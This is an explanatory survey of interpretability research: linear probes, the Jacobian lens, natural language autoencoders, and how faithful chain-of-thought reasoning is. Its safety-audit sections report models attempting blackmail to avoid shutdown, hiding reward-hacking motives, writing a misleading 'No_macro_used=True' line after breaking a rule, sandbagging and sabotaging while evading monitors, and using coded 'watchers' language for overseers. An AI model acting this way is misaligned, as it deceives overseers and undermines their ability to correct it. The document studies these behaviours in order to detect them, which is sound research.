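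These angles may measure how a passage changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, and may have little to do with truth. For any one statement, the true and false completions differ in whether the prompt told the model to support or refute it. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged.

The best evidence for stability concerns relations between concepts rather than single directions. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of descriptions paired with words, then a new description to match with a word, such as "Earth's natural satellite" for "moon". In the middle and later layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the distances between concepts formed a similar pattern across different lists of examples,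 and the patterns became more alike as the number of examples rose to 24.

A pattern of representations can keep its shape even if every direction in it changes. Suppose the step from "star" to "moon" is (3, 0) in one context and (0, 3) in another, because the whole pattern has rotated by 90 degrees. A probe along (1, 0) would detect the step in the first context but miss it in the second. A researcher who knew the rotation could still read the step in both contexts.

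Xu and colleagues tested this idea by intervening on a model's activations. They used one set of concepts to learn a mapping between two contexts, allowing only rotations and reflections so that it preserved all distances. They then took the vector between two other concepts in the first context, mapped it, and added it to the activations in the second. The model's answers shifted almost as strongly as when the vector came from the second context itself. Here, content depended on context in a way researchers could learn. But learning the mapping requires a known set of concepts in each new context, and the study didn't include contexts in which the facts were disputed.

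There is also some evidence that representations stay stable in dialogue. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that the part of activation space relevant to its task, which involved persona attributes, didn't drift as turns accumulated. However, one Llama model changed by 0.053 between the first and fifteenth turns, slightly more than the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance.

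Some reversals preserve structure. If a conversation multiplied every score along a direction by −1, the distances between statements would stay the same, and anyone who knew about the change could undo it. Lampinen's reversals are harder to correct because they affect only some subjects. Suppose the true answers to a question about sound and a question about chakras both score +2 at the start, but score +2 and −1 after the conversation. Flipping every score would correct the chakra answer's score but make the sound answer's score wrong. A researcher would have to know which subjects the conversation had affected, and Gemma's mistakes about its own identity suggest that these can include subjects the conversation was not mainly about.

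## Can activations be translated into words?

A probe scores an activation for one property, which a researcher has to choose in advance. This is a serious limit if content depends on context, because a researcher who doesn't know what role a model is playing, or which subjects a conversation has affected, may not know what to train a probe for. Some methods instead turn an activation into words, so a reader can notice things nobody thought to look for. The simplest methods produce a ranked list of single words, and the most ambitious produce several paragraphs, which can express more but are much harder to check.

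### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

After its last layer, a model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed unembedding matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a rough description of the activation. This works well in the last few layers. In earlier layers, the model represents information in different coordinates, so the output is often unreadable.

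The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, corrects for the change of coordinates. Suppose a researcher changes an activation at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final-layer activation at that position and every later one. For tiny changes the effect is linear, so a matrix, the Jacobian, can describe it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

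J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all positions t and all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual final step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged.

The averaging is meant to filter out effects that are specific to individual prompts. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in all thousand prompts. It also raises the score of "eight" by 4, but only in the ten prompts that ask how many legs an animal has. In those ten prompts, "eight" looks like the better label. But the average increase over all thousand prompts is 0.5 for "spider" and 0.04 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

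The lens assigns each vocabulary token one direction per layer and gives that direction the same label in every text. The method therefore assumes a form of the fixed-content claim, and only experiments can show whether those labels are accurate in particular contexts.

### Spiders, ants and France

Most of these experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers measured how far an activation extends along the directions for two words, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that require an unstated middle step, such swaps made the answer that fits the new word the model's first choice in 70% of trials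 on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The swap would prove little if the "spider" direction already partly encoded "eight". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model still had to work out the answer from the middle step.

The experiments that replaced Texas with California did not show whether the swapped state represented a place or just "the place whose capital is Austin". Asking about more than capitals helps settle this. The researchers made the same swap, replacing France with China, in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at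 double strength. Swaps worked best for countries. They worked poorly for number words, mostly where the original word had been only weakly present in the lens. For countries at least, this is good evidence that one direction keeps its content across several uses, though all the prompts were short and factual.

The paper uses "J-space" to mean whatever a model can express by combining a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations but has disproportionately large effects. Without using the lens, the researchers built vectors for intermediate steps that the model doesn't state, then split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder, which held most of the variance. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also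 held the J-space part fixed.

They compare this arrangement to global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. The J-space is similar in that it has a limited capacity and many later components read from it, but the researchers found no clearly separate processors competing to write to it.

Some tasks bypass the J-space altogether. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" during both tasks, so a word can appear there even when the model isn't using it for the task at hand. The model can also have information that doesn't appear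 in the lens. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, though no number appeared in the lens until the researchers asked how long the lines were.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. The most extensive removal reduced accuracy to near zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but hardly affected multiple-choice tests or sentiment classification. Performance on math problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because the written steps replaced what it would otherwise have held internally.

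### What the lens showed in safety audits

In an Anthropic test, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, before it had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", and also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words connected with artificial situations. After that, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail 13 times out of 180, up from 0.

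This is direct evidence that the removed directions helped prevent blackmail. It is weaker evidence that they represent a belief about being tested, because the list included general words such as "experiment" and "simulation", and removing their directions may have made the model less sceptical in other ways. In most responses the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

The lens also revealed a hidden objective in a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's output even when the user asked for 17 times 23. They never appeared for a comparison model, and the logit lens found neither word.

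Suspicious words can have innocent sources, however. One model was trained on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then learned to use them during reinforcement learning. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared after the first stage, before the model had learned to cheat, so those words alone could not distinguish a model that cheats from one that has learned about cheating. In another audit, "hiding" appeared before the model had anything to hide. The researchers attribute this to a system prompt that described tool calls as private. Telling a model to ignore a concept also made the concept more likely to appear than giving no instruction.

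The lens returns a list of words without showing how they fit together. The words "spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to a belief, a question or a joke. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) appears as two words. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether this is due to the models or a flaw in the method. They also warn that misbehaviour a model has practised enough might bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does.

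The lens can still supply some of the context needed to interpret other directions. When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens's output at the start of its turn, but not when it spoke as Claude. The same words appeared in 12 longer conversations, some about eight thousand tokens long, in which the assistant gradually drifted out of character. Another model had written those conversations, so the words may partly reflect that the text was unlike Sonnet 4.5's own.

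### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Its answers can express relations that a list of words cannot. To train one, researchers need activations they already know the answers for. For example, they might tell a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to report the topic. The oracle then has to generalise from these examples to questions whose answers nobody knows.

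An oracle can also guess a plausible answer from the question alone, for example when it is asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simply rewording the questions shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. When they asked about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

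### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, introduced a method in May 2026 that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder, except that English text takes the place of the list of feature strengths. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

- **The activation verbalizer** receives an activation in the place where a word's vector would normally go, along with a fixed prompt asking for a description. It writes four or five short passages.
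- **The activation reconstructor** receives only this text. It runs the text through the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns the result into a predicted activation.

If h is the activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction, training tries to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

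FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error were 0.2, the FVE would be 0.75.

Untrained copies of the model produce nonsense, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarizes what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

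The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor turns each back into a vector, and reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the descriptions with smaller errors. The reconstructor meanwhile trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The NLAs in the study finished training with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers came to write garbled text even as the FVE rose, which was one reason for adding the warm start. Training also includes a penalty, which, according to Šekrst and Geld, measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. This keeps the text close to the style of Claude's summaries. To check for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions,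 shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

The method is slow. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so researchers can read only parts of a long conversation.

### Rabbits, Russian and a rigged tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method by having Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text, then ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. With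 a large enough addition, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on an older model at a different layer. The experiment shows that the verbalizer had identified something that influences the rhyme. The rest of its text was less reliable and included a quotation about a white jacket that is not in the prompt.

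The method was more useful on a fault the developers could not explain. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one such conversation, the verbalizer's text described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model replied in Russian, and before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference to the reply. Four other conversations, with replies in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, followed the same pattern. The researchers guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they then found training data like this. This is the most convincing of the case studies, because the data could have proved the guess wrong.

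In another test, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's. A separate method that traces the influence of individual features supported this account. The text mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

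The researchers also studied a prompt in which a user asks for an odd number while the system prompt reveals that even numbers earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's text and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. The edit mentioned no particular answer, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

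### Unspoken evaluation awareness

In some runs of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning a test, yet the verbalizer's text included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had another model check the verbalizer's description for each. They counted a response as showing awareness if any description referred to a test or benchmark.

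By this measure, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness of being tested in 16% of responses on a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. The rate in ordinary use of Claude was under 1%. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it was being tested.

Nobody can observe what the model believes about its situation, so the researchers tested whether the measure changes when that belief should change. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

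The percentages themselves mean little, because they can be too high or too low. If one description in 200 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistake among 50 descriptions would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. The low figure for ordinary use shows that such mistakes are rare there, but they could be more common on text that resembles a benchmark. On the blackmail test, measured awareness was lower than what the model openly expressed, and even descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit remark about testing did not mention testing.

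It is also unclear what the measure detects. Some descriptions counted as signs of awareness because they named a benchmark's format, which a model can recognise without suspecting that it is being tested. Devbunova's probe likewise responded to the layout of prompts rather than their purpose. Rewriting a multiple-choice question as a chatty request changes both its layout and its purpose. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the experiments show some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested.

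### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit reward-model biases. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such biases. The model learned to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its reason for doing so. An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it discovered the motive behind the odd behaviour.

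According to Anthropic, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. When the agent could search just the body of text containing the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added no benefit.

The verbalizer in this game began as a copy of the dishonest model, so it had also learned from the Oxford documents. When it mentioned reward-model bias, that information might have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. There is some evidence that it came from the activation, because NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The source matters to someone who wants to know what the model represented at a particular moment, though it may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has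 learned.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld objected to treating successful reconstruction as evidence that a description is true. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation, and a description can provide that while being wrong about what the activation does.

Their example is a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose its activation is (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from any description that mentions those words. The error is then 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 for all three descriptions in the table.

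| Description | Error | What should happen if a researcher suppresses the state |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to words like "sorry"; the model is softening bad news | 0.08 | The model delivers bad news more bluntly |
| Responds to words like "sorry"; the model is estimating the reader's social class | 0.08 | Answers vary less with the reader's class |
| Responds to words like "sorry" | 0.08 | No prediction |

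If the top description is true and the middle one is false, researchers could tell them apart by experimenting on the model, but not from the training reward. The false description would get a higher reward than the true one if its wording happened to move the reconstruction closer to (0.6, 0.8).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses, without claiming that reconstruction proves them true, and check their case studies by other means. They also have some evidence that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, because deleting a single true claim from a description increased the error more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting false claims related to the text also increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Both results would be expected if claims help reconstruction more the closer they are to the text's subject,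 since true claims are usually closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing with it.

The case studies answer the objection where a separate check was possible. Training data confirmed the account of the Russian replies, and steering confirmed that the rabbit state affects the rhyme. The reward experiment is less conclusive because, as Šekrst and Geld note, the edited state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. They also point out that checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and suspicions of being tested, which safety researchers most want to read.

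The warm start doesn't fill this gap. Claude wrote its summaries from the text alone, so the verbalizer never trained on a verified description of what an activation does. The verbalizer's descriptions of the model's processing may still often be right, because Claude may have guessed well, but nobody knows how often.

Šekrst and Geld suggest testing such descriptions one clause at a time. A researcher would change a clause and run both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, its accuracy is no evidence for the clause. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the clause predicts. This makes the rabbit experiment a repeatable procedure, which could be automated for any clause that makes a definite prediction about behaviour.

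### How many of the claims are true?

A confabulation is a specific claim in a description that is false or that the activation doesn't support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more often right when they were about the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes.

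*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model split each description into claims and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of them. In one case the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The descriptions were still informative, since another judge that saw only the descriptions correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the source text.

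The error rates probably overstate how often the descriptions misreport the activation, because an activation can contain more than the text entails. The first line of the couplet doesn't mention a rabbit, so a judge could mark a correct report of the planned rhyme as unsupported. But this extra content can't explain the three invented names for one singer.

Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that it stayed flat on Claude. An index of confabulation and writing faults correlated with FVE at between 0.78 and 0.96. A rising FVE is therefore no sign that descriptions are becoming more accurate, though the correlation doesn't show that better reconstruction causes more confabulation, since both rose over the course of training. Lek and colleagues also cite a July 2026 study by Michael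 Zhang and Alex Turner, in which NLAs with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy but produced descriptions that differed in plausibility, as one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

Longer training doesn't reliably help auditors either. In the auditing game, the verbalizer's mentions of reward-model bias rose overall during training, but peaked sharply about halfway through and then fell, for reasons the researchers don't understand. When they turned verbalizers into activation oracles, the warm-start version sometimes beat versions that had gone through reinforcement learning.

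Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims by changing 1,517 of them, one at a time, in descriptions from an NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. That figure is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions didn't ruin the reconstruction, but masking their content words did, so it seems to depend on the gist. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the gist. If most of the details aren't in the activations, a verbalizer that has learned to write detailed passages has to make them up.

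Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguished identification (matching a description to the right activation) from discrimination (telling a true description of an activation from a false one). The experiment used the reconstructor as a judge, on the assumption that no human reader would do better. In each comparison, the winning description was the one that produced a vector closer to the real activation. The correct description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat copies of itself with one claim falsified only 60.2% of the time. That estimate comes from just 35 conversations, and its 95% interval, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

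Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts this result, but Denamganaï took the verbalizer's own text as the true description. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the released NLA for the same Qwen model were unsupported or contradicted. Many of the comparisons may have been between two false claims, so even a perfect judge of truth would have had no reason to prefer either. A better test would start with claims that someone had checked against the conversation.

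### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. When a description fits several possible activations, the best the reconstructor can do is aim for their average. If the average of the possible activations is μ, the lowest expected error for vectors of length 1 is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The average is (0, 0), and the lowest expected error is 2. Correctly describing the activation as "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0), so the description does not reduce the lowest expected error.

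Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out (0, 1). The table shows the share of claims that the judge found unsupported or contradicted.

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
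|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The Flow-NLA descriptions were about as informative as the others and better written, but most of their claims still had no support in the text. Like the old reward, the new one doesn't measure whether claims match the text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still favour false wording that happens to help the reconstructor.

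Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor can even develop a private code. In small artificial worlds where the truth was known exactly, they came to rely on false statements as signals in all five standard training runs. A separately trained reconstructor mostly could not use those signals. Denamganaï found no sign of such a code in the released Qwen model, where rewording a description hardly changed its reconstruction. This kind of training therefore risks producing private codes, which researchers can detect by swapping in a separately trained reconstructor.

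Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study alongside small linear classifiers that predict chosen facts from its activations, so that the model learns to keep those facts easy to predict. In the artificial worlds, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts almost perfectly and the codes disappeared. On the small model Pythia-160M, the verbalizer stated them correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never without the extra training. Probes identified the facts much more accurately and could check the verbalizer's claims. When an adversary rewrote descriptions to include lies but still reconstruct the activations well, a probe separated the lies from true claims with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on a model without the extra training. But developers must choose which facts to preserve before they train the model, so the method can't reveal a belief or a goal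 that nobody thought to include.

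## Do a model's written reasoning and self-reports mean what they say?

Many models now write a chain of thought before they answer, and anyone can read it without a probe or a verbalizer. They also answer questions about what they are thinking. But developers mostly train the reasoning to lead to good answers, not to describe accurately how the model reached them. Šekrst and Geld see the same problem here as with verbalizers: people treat text that a model learned to produce alongside a process as a report on that process.

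### Public meaning and computational role

The public meaning of a sentence is what it means in a shared language such as English. The computational role of its tokens is their effect on what the model computes next. Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime, and writes "7 × 13 = 91" before answering "no". The equation's public meaning makes it a good reason for the answer, and the later tokens may depend on it. But the model may have already computed "no" before writing the equation, because 91 is a well-known example. Or it may have needed more computation but not this equation, since every extra token gives it another pass through its layers. A researcher could distinguish these roles by editing the equation and letting the model continue.

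| Role of the line | Replaced with "91 has no factors" | Replaced with dots | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the reason | Answer changes | Answers get worse | Answers get worse |
| Gives extra computation only | No change | No change | Answers get worse |
| None | No change | No change | No change |

The equation is true and relevant in all three cases, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help. Lanham and colleagues made edits of this kind in 2023 and found that answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

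### Planted hints

A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers often test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of such switches where it does.

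In 2025 Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher rates from a similar test, but they depend on how the cases are counted. The overall rate was 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the reasoning, and 82.6% when a combination of keyword patterns and other models did. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. One possible reason is that a model can write "the user thinks it's C, but let me check" and then arrive at C, which mentions the hint without admitting its influence. The rankings were similar under both methods, so comparisons are more trustworthy than the rates.

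The test detects only one kind of omission, and reasoning that leaves out the hint may still describe the rest of the process correctly. Following a hint also takes so little computation that a model can do it without writing about it. A low rate of mentioning hints therefore doesn't show that reasoning is equally incomplete on harder tasks.

Some misbehaviour is just as easy, however. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used a Python script after the system prompt had forbidden macros and scripts, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its code. Its written reasoning didn't mention anyone checking the work, although an activation verbalizer described the line as a signal to possible checkers. The verbalizer could be wrong about the motive, but the reasoning didn't explain the misleading line at all.

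### Mazes with the wrong working

Natural language is hard to check line by line. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore trained small models from scratch on a task where a program can verify every step: finding a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The reasoning came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores next the available square n with the lowest value of

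f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n) is the number of steps from the start, and h(n) is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A square 4 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, has a value of 4 + 5 = 9. The algorithm prints a line whenever it adds a square to its list or finishes with a square, and these lines form a record of the search.

One model was trained on 500,000 mazes, each with its own search record and a correct path. A second was trained on the same mazes and paths, but each maze was paired with a search record from another maze. The table shows how both models, and a third trained on paths alone, did on new mazes of the same type.

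| Training data | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Paths and correct records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths and records from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

On cave-like mazes, irrelevant records led to even better results, with 89.1% of mazes solved compared with 56.2% for relevant records. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the lower figure to 89.1%, but the share of solved mazes with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed the two kinds of record, accuracy fell with a small proportion of irrelevant records and rose again with larger proportions. They suggest that records help because they are consistent, whether or not they are correct.

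These results show that text resembling reasoning can greatly improve a model's answers even when the text describes a different problem. So an improvement from a chain of thought is not evidence that the model reasons as the text describes. The length of the text is also poor evidence, because on an unfamiliar type of maze, the length of a model's record had almost no correlation (0.02) with the amount of searching that A* needed.

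The results are much weaker evidence about whether ordinary models use the meaning of what they write. The maze models had never learned a language, and some had learned in training to write irrelevant records. An ordinary model has already learned from vast amounts of text that what follows "7 × 13 =" depends on those numbers. Valmeekam and colleagues got results largely consistent with these when they fine-tuned an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen3 8B, on the same data, though they warn that its unknown earlier training complicates the comparison. This suggests that a pretrained model can learn to write irrelevant reasoning, but it doesn't show that models usually do.

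Their standard of validity is also strict, since a single illegal step invalidates a record that may be thousands of tokens long. A record with one illegal step could still have guided the model to the path. To test this, a researcher would have to alter a record partway through and see whether the path changed.

### "Watchers", "Redwood" and "marinade"

Words can also drift from their public meanings in ordinary reasoning models. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of covert misbehaviour in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They found that words such as "marinade", "overshadow", "illusions" and "watchers" were far more common in the models' reasoning than in ordinary web text. The Decoder reports that the models often used these words in several senses. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as on the web, according to a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*,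 a forum post about such language. The unusual words were even more frequent when the model answered science questions than in the tests for misbehaviour.

Context makes some of these words easy to understand. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes o3 as writing that it wants "to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests", where "watchers" evidently means whoever might check its work. Another passage reads "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and nothing around it suggests what "marinade" could mean.

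"Redwood" is more misleading because it looks like an ordinary name. The evaluator METR reported that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed an evaluation to organisations such as Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. But in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a follow-up to the 2025 study, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) suggest that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use the word for nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. A reader would probably misunderstand the word from a single passage but could work out its broader sense by comparing many.

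Schoen and Nitishinskaya also show why this can be difficult. They examined successive versions of o3 from before its safety training. As training went on, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to refer to oversight from outside the scenario it had been given. A glossary based on an early version would have misled someone reading a later one. These terms are also harder to spot than an obviously strange string of "illusions", and the researchers needed extensive manual review to find them.

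Clear words may still not express the distinction a researcher cares about. The same model referred to one scenario as both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", and used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it hard to say whether the model thought it was in an evaluation. Steering the model along a direction for evaluation versus deployment had mixed effects, which they take as support for the view that the model's own concept differs from that distinction.

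Words like "marinade" may have no meaning to recover. 1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning, including a more efficient private language, gradual drift, and useless habits that training reinforced because they happened to occur in successful attempts. Removing the words should greatly reduce performance if they belong to a working language, but barely affect it if they are useless habits.

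*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that three open models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. A forum version of the work reports that performance dropped when the illegible text was removed, which is evidence that the text is not entirely useless. But it may contain only a few useful words, which a good reader might be able to pick out. Deleting text also leaves the model with reasoning unlike any it would normally write, which could lower performance by itself.

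Researchers disagree about how general the problem is. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a researcher on the OpenAI study attributes most of o3's repeated words to its later safety training. The researcher thinks training for capability alone changes what a model's words mean, and expects this to happen in other models unless developers prevent it. Another commenter replies that no other company's models write as strangely as o3. Outsiders can't easily settle this because they rarely know whether a company has trained its models to write legibly.

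### Reasoning that models don't write down

A chain of thought may also be clear and accurate but leave out part of the process. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. The models also seemed unable to disguise their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking, when tested on controlling how it wrote its reasoning, succeeded in only 0.3% of chains 10,000 characters long.

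By September the position had changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. They found no evidence that it hid its reasoning in apparently unrelated text.

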